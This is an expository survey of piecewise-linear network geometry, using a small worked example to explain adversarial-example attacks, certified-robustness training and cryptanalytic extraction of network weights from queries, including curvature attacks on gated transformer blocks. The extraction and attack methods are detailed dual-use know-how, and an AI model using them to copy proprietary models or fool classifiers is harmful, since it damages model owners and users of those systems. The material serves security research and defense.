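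Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. Designers choose ReLU and similar units for this behavior, which makes training easier. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of the training loss at an image and changes every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. A maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Goodfellow et al. took the success of such a simple method as evidence for their explanation. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, proposed a rival explanation, that the boundary between labels is tilted so that it passes close to the data.

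Sotoudeh and Thakur tested the linear explanation with ExactLine, their algorithm for finding every kink in a network's output along a line. The line between an image and its FGSM version crossed many pieces, whereas it would have crossed no kinks if one local map covered both images. For ordinarily trained networks on one of their data sets, the FGSM direction crossed a median of 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of length as a random direction. For about a quarter of the images, though, it crossed no more than the random direction.

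The pieces could still have had nearly the same slope, so the researchers also compared their gradients. The gradient, averaged along the line, differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250%. They concluded that the basic assumption of the linear explanation is false.

Their result rules out the strict version, in which the image and its adversarial example share a local map. A looser version may still hold, because the 250% figure compares whole gradients, while FGSM only needs the slope along the direction of its step to have the right sign on average. The label did change in the cases they tested.

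### Following the slope too far

FGSM takes one step of a fixed size, while DeepFool, a 2016 attack, searches for a small change. It approximates the network by its local linear map and moves to the nearest point where that map predicts a different label. If the correct label's score is g higher than the other label's, that point is at distance |g| / ‖∇g‖. If the network's prediction hasn't changed there, DeepFool repeats the step from the new point.

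At (1, 2) in the running example, f is 3.5 and its gradient is (1, 1). The local map predicts a label change at (−0.75, 0.25), a Euclidean distance of 3.5/√2 ≈ 2.47 away. But the path to that point leaves the top wedge after a distance of 2.12 and enters the left wedge, where f is 0.5 everywhere. The label is still positive there, and the gradient is zero, so DeepFool has no direction for its next step. The nearest label change is in the right wedge, at (1.55, 0.35), which is 1.74 from the start.

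FGSM also fails here. It lowers both inputs equally, so f falls to 0.5 at ε = 1.5 and stays there for any larger ε. But raising x1 by 1.375 and lowering x2 by the same amount is enough to change the label.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and returns to the permitted set whenever a step leaves it. If each input may change by up to 1.4, PGD starting from (1, 2) ends at (−0.4, 0.6), where f is 0.7 and no small permitted change lowers it. From a random starting point in the right wedge, PGD reaches (2.4, 0.6), where f is −0.1. The right wedge covers about 21% of the permitted box, so ten random starts have roughly a 90% chance of success. In an image network, useful starting points may be much rarer, and researchers sometimes use thousands of starts.

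### The nearest adversarial input in one region

An attacker can find the nearest adversarial input in any single region exactly. For an input x, the attacker looks for the x′ that minimizes ‖x′ − x‖ under three conditions:

- x′ lies in the region.
- According to the region's local map, a chosen wrong label scores at least as high as the right one.
- x′ is a valid input, for example an image whose pixels are all between 0 and 1.

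All these conditions are linear, so the problem is a convex program, which standard solvers handle efficiently. It is a quadratic program if distance is Euclidean, and a linear program if distance is measured as the largest change to any one input. The attacker solves one program for each wrong label and keeps the nearest result.

In the running example, there are four regions to check:

| Region | Nearest input with a negative label | Distance from (1, 2) |
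|---|---|---|
| Top | None | – |
| Left | None | – |
| Right | (1.55, 0.35) | 1.74 |
| Bottom | (0.125, −0.125) | 2.30 |

The smallest distance, 1.74, is the exact robustness radius. An image network has far too many regions to check them all, so an attacker has to choose which ones to search.

### Choosing regions at random

Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, found it impractical to search by moving from one region to its neighbor along the boundary between labels. The solution in a region usually lies where many of its sides meet, and the number of regions around such a point grows exponentially with the number of sides that meet there.

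They choose regions by picking random points instead. Their attack starts from an adversarial example found by DeepFool and checks the region of the original image. It then picks points near the best adversarial inputs so far and solves the convex program in each point's region. To avoid focusing on one area too early, it also searches around inputs up to 1.5 times as far from the original image as the best one. With their settings, the attack checks at most 1,531 regions per image.

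A mixed-integer solver confirmed that the attack found the true minimum for all 50 test images on two digit classifiers with 50 and 65 hidden neurons. The Carlini-Wagner attack, a gradient-based method then considered the strongest, overshot the minimum by an average of 3% and 7% on the two classifiers, and by 45% in the worst case.

Croce and Hein then tested 18 networks with up to 10,240 hidden neurons. On 16 of them, the changes found by Carlini-Wagner were 1.3% to 9% larger on average than those found by their method. They also count a 17th network as a success, where the averages were almost equal but Carlini-Wagner found no adversarial example for 12% of the images. Results on individual images varied much more, with the Carlini-Wagner change five times as large on one image and only 27% as large on another.

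### Scaling up to millions of neurons

*Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (Croce, Rauber and Hein, 2019) extended the attack to a residual network with 2.9 million units. For small color photographs, the inequalities describing one region of this network would have about 8.9 billion coefficients. The new solver doesn't store them, because it only needs to multiply the coefficient matrix by vectors, which it can do with forward and backward passes through the network on a graphics processor. It also abandons a region as soon as a lower bound shows that the region cannot improve on the best result so far. It was about a thousand times faster than the old solver.

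The researchers measured robust accuracy, the share of images that a network still classifies correctly when an attacker may move each one by a given distance. A lower figure means a stronger attack. The table shows an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier and a digit classifier trained to resist limited changes to every pixel. The times are for 500 CIFAR-10 images.

| Attack | Digits, distance 2.0 | CIFAR-10, distance 0.2 | Time |
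|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 91.8% | 51.2% | Under a minute |
| Carlini-Wagner, 100,000 steps | 64.4% | 43.2% | 55 hours |
| PGD, 10,000 starts | 53.6% | 42.2% | 18 hours per distance |
| Region search | 3.2% | 43.4% | 150 hours |

The digit classifier was an extreme case of the other attacks making a weak network look robust. The gradient-based attacks did especially badly on networks trained, like this one, against changes limited pixel by pixel rather than by Euclidean distance. On CIFAR-10, the three slower attacks gave similar results. On the 2.9-million-unit networks, region search lowered robust accuracy by at most three percentage points more than PGD with 1,000 starts. Its main advantage was consistency. Across the 45 comparisons in the main experiment, robust accuracy under region search was never more than 5 points above that under the best attack, while under PGD with 10,000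 starts it was once 50 points above.

The number of regions the search needs varies greatly. On an ordinary traffic-sign classifier, searching about 15 regions gave almost the same results as searching several hundred. Some of these regions were wide enough to contain two clearly different images, even though an image is often very close to one of its region's sides.

### Searching outward from the input

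A random search cannot prove that it has found the nearest adversarial example. Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019), in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, describe GeoCert, which can. It visits regions in order of distance:

1. It computes the distance from the input to each side of the input's region and puts the sides in a queue, nearest first.
2. It takes the nearest side from the queue. If that side is a boundary between labels, the search ends, and the distance is the exact robustness radius.
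3. Otherwise it enters the region beyond, adds the sides of that region to the queue and returns to step 2.

In the running example, the side nearest to (1, 2) is the boundary of h2, at a distance of 0.71. The boundary of h1 is at 2.12. GeoCert crosses the boundary of h2 into the right wedge, where it finds the boundary between labels at 1.74 and another part of h1's boundary at 2.24. The label boundary is now first in the queue, so 1.74 is the exact distance to the nearest change of label. GeoCert finds it without visiting the other two wedges.

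Every distance the search takes from the queue is a proven lower bound on the radius, so the search is useful even if it stops early. A limit on the network's steepness improves the first bound. The steepest slope of f in any region is √10, so the input must move at least 3.5/√10 ≈ 1.11 for f to fall from 3.5 to zero. GeoCert can start from such a bound and use it to postpone regions where the correct label has a large lead.

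Jordan and colleagues tested GeoCert on very small networks that distinguish the digits 1 and 7. For Euclidean distance, GeoCert took 4.8 seconds per image on a network with 70 hidden neurons and 22 seconds on one with 40. Mixed-integer search took 4.0 and 5.8 seconds on the same networks. On a 60-neuron network, neither method finished in five minutes, but GeoCert had proved larger radii by then, for instance 2.25 against 2.0. The comparison favors GeoCert somewhat, because the mixed-integer program tried only the distances 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on.

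### Searching activation patterns with a verifier's bounds

BaB-Attack uses branch and bound, the main search strategy of modern verifiers, to look for adversarial examples. Zhang, Wang and colleagues designed it for images on which ordinary attacks fail (*A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, 2022).

A verifier usually splits the subproblem with the worst bound first, which gives a wide, shallow search tree. An attacker needs only one adversarial example, so BaB-Attack tries to go deep quickly. It splits on several neurons at once, computes a lower bound for each resulting subproblem and discards those whose bound is above zero. It then keeps a random selection of the rest, favoring those with the lowest bounds, and splits again. Once it has fixed enough neurons, a mixed-integer solver searches what remains.

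In the running example with changes of up to 1.4 per input, f is at least 0.7 when h2 is off, so BaB-Attack can discard this case, where PGD got stuck. With h2 on, the minimum is −0.1, at (2.4, 0.6).

BaB-Attack also uses near misses, inputs on which PGD almost changed the label. For example, if a neuron is in the same state, on or off, for at least 90% of the near misses, the program can fix it in that state. The program also starts with every neuron fixed to the activation pattern of one near miss, frees the neurons whose states differ across the near misses, and uses the solver to search for a better input.

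The researchers first ran PGD with 500 random starts and AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks that need no tuning. They then removed the images that α,β-CROWN could prove robust. The table shows the results of the two exact searches on the unresolved images, with a limit of one hour each. The times are averages for successful attacks.

| Network | Standard attacks succeeded | Unresolved | Mixed-integer solver | BaB-Attack |
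|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits A | 1,576 | 47 | 20 (66 s) | 20 (36 s) |
| Digits B | 2,271 | 616 | 20 (2,210 s) | 32 (167 s) |
| CIFAR-10 C | 1,664 | 151 | 3 (989 s) | 3 (55 s) |
| CIFAR-10 D | 1,643 | 265 | 1 (867 s) | 1 (96 s) |
| CIFAR-10 E | 2,069 | 914 | 3 (1,852 s) | 6 (108 s) |
| CIFAR-10 F | 4,207 | 1,207 | 9 (938 s) | 26 (66 s) |

In total, BaB-Attack succeeded on 88 of the 3,200 unresolved images. Square, the best of six other attacks, succeeded on seven. But standard attacks had already succeeded on 13,430 images, so BaB-Attack raised that number by less than 1%.

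It also relied heavily on gradient attacks. On Digits B, the top-down search alone found only six adversarial examples. Adding the search around near misses raised the number to 31.

### Training for larger regions

Engineers can use the same geometry for defense. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, compare two distances for each input:

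- d_B is the distance to the edge of the input's region.
- d_D is the distance at which the local map predicts a label change.

If d_D is no larger than d_B, the predicted change lies within the region, and d_D is the exact robustness radius. Otherwise the radius is at least d_B. At (1, 2) in the running example, d_B is 0.71 and d_D is 2.47, so we know only that the radius is at least 0.71. At (2, 0.6), f is 0.3, d_D is 0.09 and d_B is 0.99, so the radius is exactly 0.09.

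In an ordinary image network, d_B is usually too small to be useful. The researchers therefore add a penalty to the training loss:

max(0, 1 − d_B/γ_B) + max(0, 1 − d_D/γ_D).

Here γ_B and γ_D are target distances, and d_D is negative if the network misclassifies the example. The penalty pushes both the region's edge and the label boundary away from each training example.

To see whether the region term mattered, they also trained networks with only the label term. A separate verifier then computed the average radius that it could certify:

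| Network | Label term only | Both terms |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, 1 hidden layer | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Traffic signs, 10 hidden layers | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Digits, 1 hidden layer | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Digits, 10 hidden layers | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| Clothing, 1 hidden layer | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Clothing, 10 hidden layers | 0.13 | 0.68 |

A network can have a larger certified radius without being more robust. For the digit network with one hidden layer, the Carlini-Wagner attack had to change inputs by an average distance of 1.69 with either kind of training. The region term may only have made that network easier to verify.

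Larger regions also leave fewer unstable neurons. For 1,000 digit images, the penalty cut the running time of a mixed-integer verifier from almost 2,000 minutes to between 35 and 79 minutes. The verifier could certify almost none of the images for the ordinary network, but at least 99.3% of them for the networks trained with the penalty.

On the traffic-sign network with one hidden layer, the simple comparison of d_B and d_D gave the exact radius for 99.97% of the test images, up from 1.12% with ordinary training. The researchers could therefore check the Carlini-Wagner attack against the exact radii. For 2,330 of 12,630 images, the attack's changes were at least 10% larger than the exact radius. The attack took 16,327 seconds, while the exact method took 1,701.

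The approach works less well on other networks. The comparison gave an exact radius for only 0.2% of digits on the one-layer network and for almost no images on convolutional networks. Accuracy can also fall, as on CIFAR-10, where the error on unaltered photographs rose from 24.6% to 34.6%.

Ordinary training may already enlarge regions a little. Zhu, Lin and Tang (2020), in *Bounding the Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks*, estimated the number of regions around images in small networks that distinguish the digits 0 and 4. Boundaries tended to move away from the training images during training, but the area around a training image still tended to contain more regions than the area around a random point.

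### Defenses that hide gradients

Some defenses stop gradient attacks without making the network robust. Multiplying f in the running example by 1,000 changes no labels, but it makes the gradient of the usual training loss at (1, 2) proportional to e^(−3500), which a computer rounds to zero. PGD on this loss then can't move from (1, 2), even though the nearest adversarial example is still 1.74 away.

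Region search still finds the adversarial example after f is multiplied by 1,000, because the scaling doesn't move any region's boundary and 1,000f ≤ 0 holds for exactly the same inputs as f ≤ 0. If the local map in some region is completely flat, the convex program shows that the region contains no adversarial example, and the search tries another. An attacker could also repair PGD by using the gradient of f instead of the gradient of the loss, but would first have to notice the problem.

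Croce and Hein expect their attack to resist such defenses because of this independence from gradients. However, they tested it only on ordinary and adversarially trained networks, not on defenses designed to hide gradients. A defense could also remove the linear pieces, for instance by using a smooth activation. Standard preprocessing can remove them too, for example by dividing each image by its own standard deviation. Croce, Rauber and Hein had to replace this step with division by a constant before attacking their largest networks.

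### When region search is worth the cost

For most evaluations, gradient attacks are still the better first choice. They find the great majority of known adversarial examples and usually take seconds, while BaB-Attack can take minutes per image. Even SuperSimple's basic gradient attack found nearly as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN in the 2026 verification competition.

Region search is most useful for the remaining cases, when the network is small enough for a verifier. On SoundnessBench, for instance, α,β-CROWN found many counterexamples that SuperSimple missed. The developers had built BaB-Attack into α,β-CROWN in 2022, according to Zhang's slides for *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks*, but the competition results don't show how many of the counterexamples came from BaB-Attack.

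Verifiers typically combine both kinds of search. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) describes a verifier that runs PGD for 40 steps before branch and bound and repeatedly runs another gradient attack during branch and bound.

Region search currently offers little for large vision models. Zhang and colleagues say BaB-Attack is not intended for models that verifiers cannot handle. The randomized attack of 2019 could handle networks with millions of neurons, but at that size it was about as strong as PGD.

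### Attacking smooth networks

Gradient attacks such as FGSM and PGD also work on smooth networks without modification, because they rely on a slope that predicts the effect of a small step rather than on linear pieces. GELU, softmax and normalization all have such a slope. The attacks run the same risk of stopping at a local minimum as they do on ReLU networks.

Suppose GELU replaces ReLU in the running example. The ReLU network's nearest adversarial input, (1.55, 0.35), now gives f = 0.22, so its label stays positive. A gradient search starting there can quickly find a label change at about (1.59, 0.30), which is 1.80 from the original input.

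For the GELU network, it is hard to prove that no closer adversarial example exists. In the ReLU network, each region's adversarial inputs formed a polytope, and a convex program found the nearest point in it. The GELU network has no finite list of regions to check, the boundary between its labels is curved, and its set of adversarial inputs need not be convex. A verifier can still prove a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, but that bound may never reach the true distance.

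## Recovering a network's weights from its outputs

Companies often let customers submit inputs to a network and read its outputs without seeing its weights or intermediate values, for example by running it on the company's servers. Model extraction is the attempt to work out the weights from such queries. A successful attacker gets a copy of a model that may have been expensive to train, and can compute its gradients, which makes adversarial examples easier to find.

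Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, compare recovering a network's weights to breaking a cipher, where an attacker chooses messages, sees them encrypted and tries to work out the key. Unlike ciphers, networks are designed to be accurate rather than to resist such attacks. They assume that the attacker knows the architecture of a ReLU network, can submit any numbers as inputs, and sees the network's exact outputs, computed in 64-bit arithmetic.

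### Reading a neuron's weights at a kink

Suppose the attacker queries the running example along the line (t, 1):

| t | Output f | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Below −1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| −1 to 1 | t + 1.5 | 1 |
| Above 1 | −t + 3.5 | −1 |

The slope is 1 at t = 0 and −1 at t = 3, so there must be a kink in between. If there is only one, it lies where the lines t + 1.5 and −t + 3.5 meet, at t = 1 with f = 2.5. One more query confirms that f(1, 1) = 2.5. If the value were different, there would be more than one kink, and the attacker would search a shorter interval.

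At (1, 1) only h2 switches, so the change in the gradient, (−2, 2), equals h2's input weights multiplied by its output weight. At t = −1 the gradient changes from (0, 0) to (1, 1), which gives the weights of h1 in the same way.

The attacker can measure these changes without computing gradients. For a small step ε in a direction e, the quantity

f(x + εe) + f(x − εe) − 2f(x)

is zero wherever f is linear. At a kink it equals ε · a · |w · e|, where w is the switching neuron's input weights and a is its output weight. At (1, 1) with ε = 0.1, a step in x1 gives 2.4 + 2.4 − 5.0 = −0.2, and a step in x2 gives 2.6 + 2.2 − 5.0 = −0.2, so the two weights have the same size. A step in both inputs at once gives 2.7 + 2.3 − 5.0 = 0, so they have opposite signs and w is a multiple of (1, −1). The pre-activation must be zero at (1, 1), so the bias is 0.

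The attacker cannot find the scale of a neuron's input weights w, but doesn't need to, because doubling the input weights and bias and halving the neuron's output weight leaves the network's function unchanged. The order of the neurons in a layer doesn't matter either.

### Finding which side is on

The sign of w does matter. A neuron with weights (−1, 1) has the same boundary as h2 and causes the same change in gradient, but it is on where h2 is off. The two neurons' outputs differ only by a linear function, since max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z.

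To find the sign, the attacker can change h2's pre-activation while keeping h1's at 2. Moving from (1, 1) to (0.5, 1.5) leaves f at 2.5, while moving to (1.5, 0.5) lowers it to 0.5. A neuron that is off contributes nothing to f, so h2 must be off at (0.5, 1.5) and on at (1.5, 0.5). Its weights therefore point in the direction (1, −1).

This test requires controlling every pre-activation in the layer, which is generally impossible if the layer has more neurons than inputs. In that case, Carlini and colleagues try every combination of signs. A layer of 64 neurons has 2⁶⁴, or about 2 × 10¹⁹, combinations.

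*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) replaces this search with three methods whose running time grows only polynomially with the number of neurons. In one, the "neuron wiggle", the attacker starts at a kink and computes a small change to the input that moves the target neuron's pre-activation much more than those of its neighbors. The neuron passes this change to later layers only on the side of the kink where it is on, so the output usually changes more on that side. A single kink can give the wrong sign, so the attacker takes a vote over many. The paper demonstrates sign recovery on a network that takes small color photographs (3,072 inputs) and has eight hidden layers of 256 neurons.

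In *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) cite experiments in which the wiggle often got some signs wrong and testing more kinks did not reliably help. Even a few wrong signs can ruin the recovery of later layers, so the attacker has to try combinations of signs for the doubtful neurons, which is practical only if there are few.

Chen and colleagues attacked networks with PReLU, an activation function that multiplies negative inputs by a learned slope s instead of setting them to zero. The change in gradient at a kink is a(1 − s)w, so it still gives the weights up to scale. But the neuron contributes on both sides of the kink, so the test with unchanged outputs no longer works and the wiggle becomes less reliable. They developed new methods that find s and the sign together, and used them to extract complete networks on one processor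 core.

### Peeling off the layers

In a deeper network, the attacker doesn't know at first which layer a kink belongs to. Suppose the running example has a third neuron, h3 = max(0, f). Its boundary bends, so its kinks give the direction (−1, 3) in the right wedge and (−2, 2) in the bottom wedge. A first-layer neuron gives the same direction everywhere, so the attacker collects many kinks and keeps the directions that recur.

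Once the first layer is known, the attacker can compute its outputs for any input and treat the second layer as the new first one. In the right wedge, where h1 and h2 are both on, the boundary of h3 has the direction

(−1, 3) = 1 · (1, 1) − 2 · (1, −1),

so h3's weights for h1 and h2 are in the ratio 1 to −2.

Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, proved that the boundaries between a network's linear regions are often enough to recover its weights and architecture. If one neuron's boundary bends where it meets another's, the neuron whose boundary bends is in the deeper layer. Their theorem covers almost all fully connected networks in which the boundaries of every two connected neurons meet and neighboring regions have different linear functions. If the boundaries of two connected neurons never meet, the weight between them may have no effect on the output,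 and then no attacker could recover it. In experiments, they recovered the first layer of networks with up to four layers, and most of the second layer of two-layer networks.

Carlini and colleagues made the approach more precise. At any one kink, about half of the previous layer's neurons are typically off, so the attacker learns nothing about the weights attached to them and must combine partial results from several kinks. Rounding errors also grow with depth. An error of about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer can become 10⁻⁴ in the second, which may make the third impossible to recover. The attacker therefore uses the partial copy to predict where a neuron's kinks should be, queries the real network nearby to find their exact positions, and solves for the weights again.

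| Layer sizes, from input to output | Parameters | Queries | Largest error in the copy's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784–32–1 | 25,120 | 600,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 784–128–1 | 100,480 | 3.0 million | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10–10–10–1 | 210 | 66,000 | 4 × 10⁻¹² |
| 10–20–20–1 | 420 | 140,000 | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| 40–20–10–10–1 | 1,110 | 230,000 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 80–40–20–1 | 4,020 | 370,000 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |

The attack took less than an hour on the largest of these networks, which recognizes handwritten digits. Rolnick and Körding's method needed about 4.2 million queries for the 210-parameter network and failed ten times on the 420-parameter network.

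Later attacks need less prior knowledge. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, guess a layer's width, starting from 1. If the guess exceeds the true width by k, the weight vectors recovered for the next layer end in exactly k zeros. Their complete attacks succeeded on a range of fully connected networks.

*Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does the same for convolutional networks. Each position of a convolution filter acts as a neuron whose weights are zero outside a small patch of the image, so the pattern of zeros shows the filter's size and spacing. Max-pooling adds another kind of kink, where two values tie for the maximum. The researchers recovered the architecture of every network they tested.

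### When the network returns only a label

Many services return only a label, such as "dog", without the scores. The attacker can then locate only the boundary between labels. In the running example, that boundary is the bent line f = 0. It bends at (0.125, −0.125), which gives the attacker one point on the boundary of h1.

With d inputs, each bend is a flat piece of d − 2 dimensions. Two bends caused by the same first-layer neuron usually determine that neuron's whole boundary, which has d − 1 dimensions. The boundary then gives the neuron's weights up to scale and sign. The attacker can then remove the layer as before.

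The first attack of this kind, from 2024, took exponential time. In 2025, Carlini and colleagues presented one that they said runs in polynomial time. In October 2025, Ito, Miura and Todo disputed this in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* The polynomial-time claim assumes that an attacker can find bends for every neuron with a reasonable number of queries. In trained networks, Ito and colleagues found neurons that almost never switch, and the number of queries needed to see one of them switch grew exponentially with depth.

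Neurons that are always off do no harm, because they contribute nothing. Neurons that are always on do contribute, so the attacker can't leave them out. The running example has a similar problem. The boundary between its labels never meets the boundary of h2, so labels alone cannot show where h2 switches. Leaving out h2 would give h1 + 0.5, which is positive everywhere and therefore assigns some wrong labels. But the function

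h1 − 2(x1 − x2) + 0.5,

which treats h2 as always on, gives the correct label for every input.

Ito and colleagues propose a similar remedy, called cross-layer extraction. The attacker uses bends caused by neurons in the next layer to work out what the always-on neuron contributes. The copy matches the original network as long as that neuron stays on. This makes the attack more practical, but their criticism still applies to the original method, which is polynomial only if every neuron that matters switches often enough.

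Two works from September 2026 address another weakness, the recovery of signs. The 2025 attack follows the label boundary from a bend and measures how soon a neuron in a later layer switches, which tends to happen sooner on the side where the target neuron is on. In *Normal Alignment*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this method on a photograph classifier with eight hidden layers of 64 neurons. Each comparison gave the right sign only 52% to 57% of the time, little better than guessing.

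Tang and colleagues' method compares the gradients that determine the label boundary's direction on the two sides of a bend. The gradient is longer on average where the target neuron is on, because it includes that neuron's contribution. At the bend in the running example, the gradient is (−1, 3) with h1 on, with length 3.16, and (−2, 2) with h1 off, with length 2.83. By combining many such comparisons with a system of linear equations, Tang and colleagues recovered all 512 signs, while the older method combined with similar equations recovered 469. They also recovered all 320 signs of a digit classifier, using about 440 million queries.

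These tests covered only the recovery of the signs. Tang and colleagues assumed that the attacker already knew the earlier layers and the current layer's weights up to sign. For the photograph classifier, they also computed the boundary directions from the true weights and estimated that a real attacker would need about 2.4 billion queries.

In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) carried out the whole attack using only labels. Their sign recovery reuses data from the weight recovery, so it usually needs no extra queries. It found 506 of 510 signs in layers 2 to 5 of a digit classifier with five hidden layers of 128 neurons. The complete attack succeeded on smaller networks that classify digits and clothing, with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons. The copies agreed with the originals on more than 98% of 100,000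 inputs, which were random numbers rather than images. Carlini and his co-authors also demonstrated a complete attack, but on an artificial network whose weights did not come from training.

### Precision, size and defenses

Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, note that the polynomial-time attacks typically rely on 64-bit arithmetic and work only on fairly small or simple networks. Even the 2023 photograph network has only about 1.2 million parameters. Many deployed networks use 16-bit numbers. In one common 16-bit format, neighboring numbers between 2 and 4 are about 0.002 apart, so the small differences the attacker measures can be rounded away.

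Rounding the output is a weak defense, though. If the running example returned f to two decimal places, a step of 0.001 at (1, 1) would reveal nothing. A step of 1 still works if the attacker changes only x1, because it crosses no other boundary. The result is 1.5 + 1.5 − 5.0 = −2, which rounding hardly affects. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that defeats rounding in this way.

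In 2025, Kurian and Aysu proposed TraintoDefend as the first defense designed for this kind of attack. During training, it penalizes differences between the weights of selected pairs of neurons. If two neurons switch at the same point, the change in gradient mixes their weights, and the attacker can't tell the two sets apart. Kurian and Aysu reported that existing attacks did not succeed within a 48-hour limit.

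In November 2026, Wu and colleagues showed that neurons with similar weights can switch at different inputs. For example, neurons with pre-activations x1 − x2 and x1 − x2 + 0.2 have parallel boundaries about 0.14 apart, and an attacker who takes smaller steps can measure each one separately. The existing attack failed mainly because it assigned two kinks to the same neuron if enough of the weights measured at them matched, even when the others were very different.

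The researchers replaced this rule with one that compares all the available weights and the bias. On six protected digit classifiers, the change raised the share of first-layer neurons whose weights the attack recovered, up to scale and sign, from 0% to 100%. The largest relative error was about 2 × 10⁻⁷. A company could still limit or monitor queries, which the study did not consider.

### Curvature instead of kinks

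Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2020 that any activation function that is not piecewise linear would prevent their attack. But the curvature of a smooth network also depends on its weights.

If a neuron with activation function φ contributes a · φ(w · x + b) to the output, its second derivatives form the matrix

a · φ″(w · x + b) · w wᵀ,

where w wᵀ is the table of all products of two entries of w. For a whole layer, the second derivatives are a sum of such matrices, one per neuron. If GELU replaces ReLU in the running example, w wᵀ has rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) for h1, and rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1) for h2. Only the factors in front of them depend on the input:

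| Input | Factor for h1 | Factor for h2 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.798 | −1.596 |
| (1, 1) | −0.108 | −1.596 |
| (1, 2) | −0.031 | −0.484 |

An attacker who measures the second derivatives at (1, 1) gets the sum, a matrix with rows (−1.704, 1.488) and (1.488, −1.704). The weight vectors of h1 and h2 are perpendicular, so they are the eigenvectors of this matrix, and one measurement is enough. A layer with many neurons requires several measurements and a search for the matrices w wᵀ that those measurements have in common.

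A ReLU network fits the same description, except that all of its curvature is concentrated at the kinks.

Curvature alone doesn't determine the sign of w, because w and −w give the same matrix. For GELU and SiLU, as for ReLU, φ(−z) = φ(z) − z, so changing the sign of w adds only a linear term. According to *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, Asselineau and colleagues analyzed this symmetry in work presented at CRYPTO 2026. They extended weight recovery to ungated networks that use GELU, SiLU and related activations.

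*Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (Hasan and Vassilev, 2026) applies the idea to 64-input feed-forward layers with GELU or SiLU from small vision transformers. Measuring all the second derivatives at one point takes 2 × 64² + 1 = 8,193 queries, and the same queries give a separate matrix for every output. The attack needs only 16 of these matrices.

The average cosine similarity between the recovered and true weight directions was 0.919 for GELU and 0.940 for SiLU. These correspond to angles of roughly 23 and 20 degrees, so the recovery is far less exact than for ReLU networks. Hasan and Vassilev still built a working copy of the layer by keeping the recovered directions and fitting its other parameters to further queries. With the copy in place of the original layer, the model's predictions stayed the same for more than 92% of images, and its accuracy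 changed by at most 1.24 percentage points. Rounding the outputs or adding noise made recovery much worse, but using larger steps restored most of it.

### Gated blocks and deployed language models

A gated unit computes φ(g) · u, with the gate g = w_g · x and the other branch u = w_u · x. Its second derivatives are

φ″(g) · u · w_g w_gᵀ + φ′(g) · (w_g w_uᵀ + w_u w_gᵀ),

multiplied by the unit's output weight. Only the gate's weights appear in a matrix of the form w wᵀ, so *Antipodal Separation* uses the curvature to find candidates for their direction.

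The attack compares the outputs at x and −x to find the sign and size of the gate's weights, along with the other weights. Suppose a single SwiGLU unit has g = 1 and u = 2 at x. Its output is 1.462 at x and 0.538 at −x, so half the sum is 1 and half the difference is 0.462. Flipping the sign of the gate's weights would change half the sum to −1 but leave half the difference at 0.462. The attacker can therefore use the differences to find the size of the gate's weights and the other branch's contribution, then use the sums to find the sign.

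The August 2026 paper reports tests on blocks from open language models. On six layers of a Qwen model, with all 1,024 inputs and 128 of the outputs, the copy's median output error was between 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 9 × 10⁻⁶ of the output's size. In a test restricted to 256 inputs, the attack found every gate direction in a Llama block with 8,192 gated units. These tests used high-precision arithmetic. In four lower-precision tests, the median error was between 0.3% and 4.6%, and none of the copies matched every stored weight.

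Both curvature attacks require the attacker to choose the exact vector that enters a single block and read the exact vector that comes out. Users of a deployed language model can't do this. They submit text, which passes through token embeddings, attention and normalization before it reaches a feed-forward block. The block's output then passes through the remaining layers before users see any words or probabilities. *Antipodal Separation* states that working out a block's responses from the model's final outputs is an unsolved problem, so these results are not attacks on a deployed language model.

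The same paper describes earlier work by Carlini and others that recovered the weight matrix of a language model's final layer, up to a change of basis, from the probabilities a service returned through its ordinary interface. That layer is exactly linear, and no later layer obscures its output.
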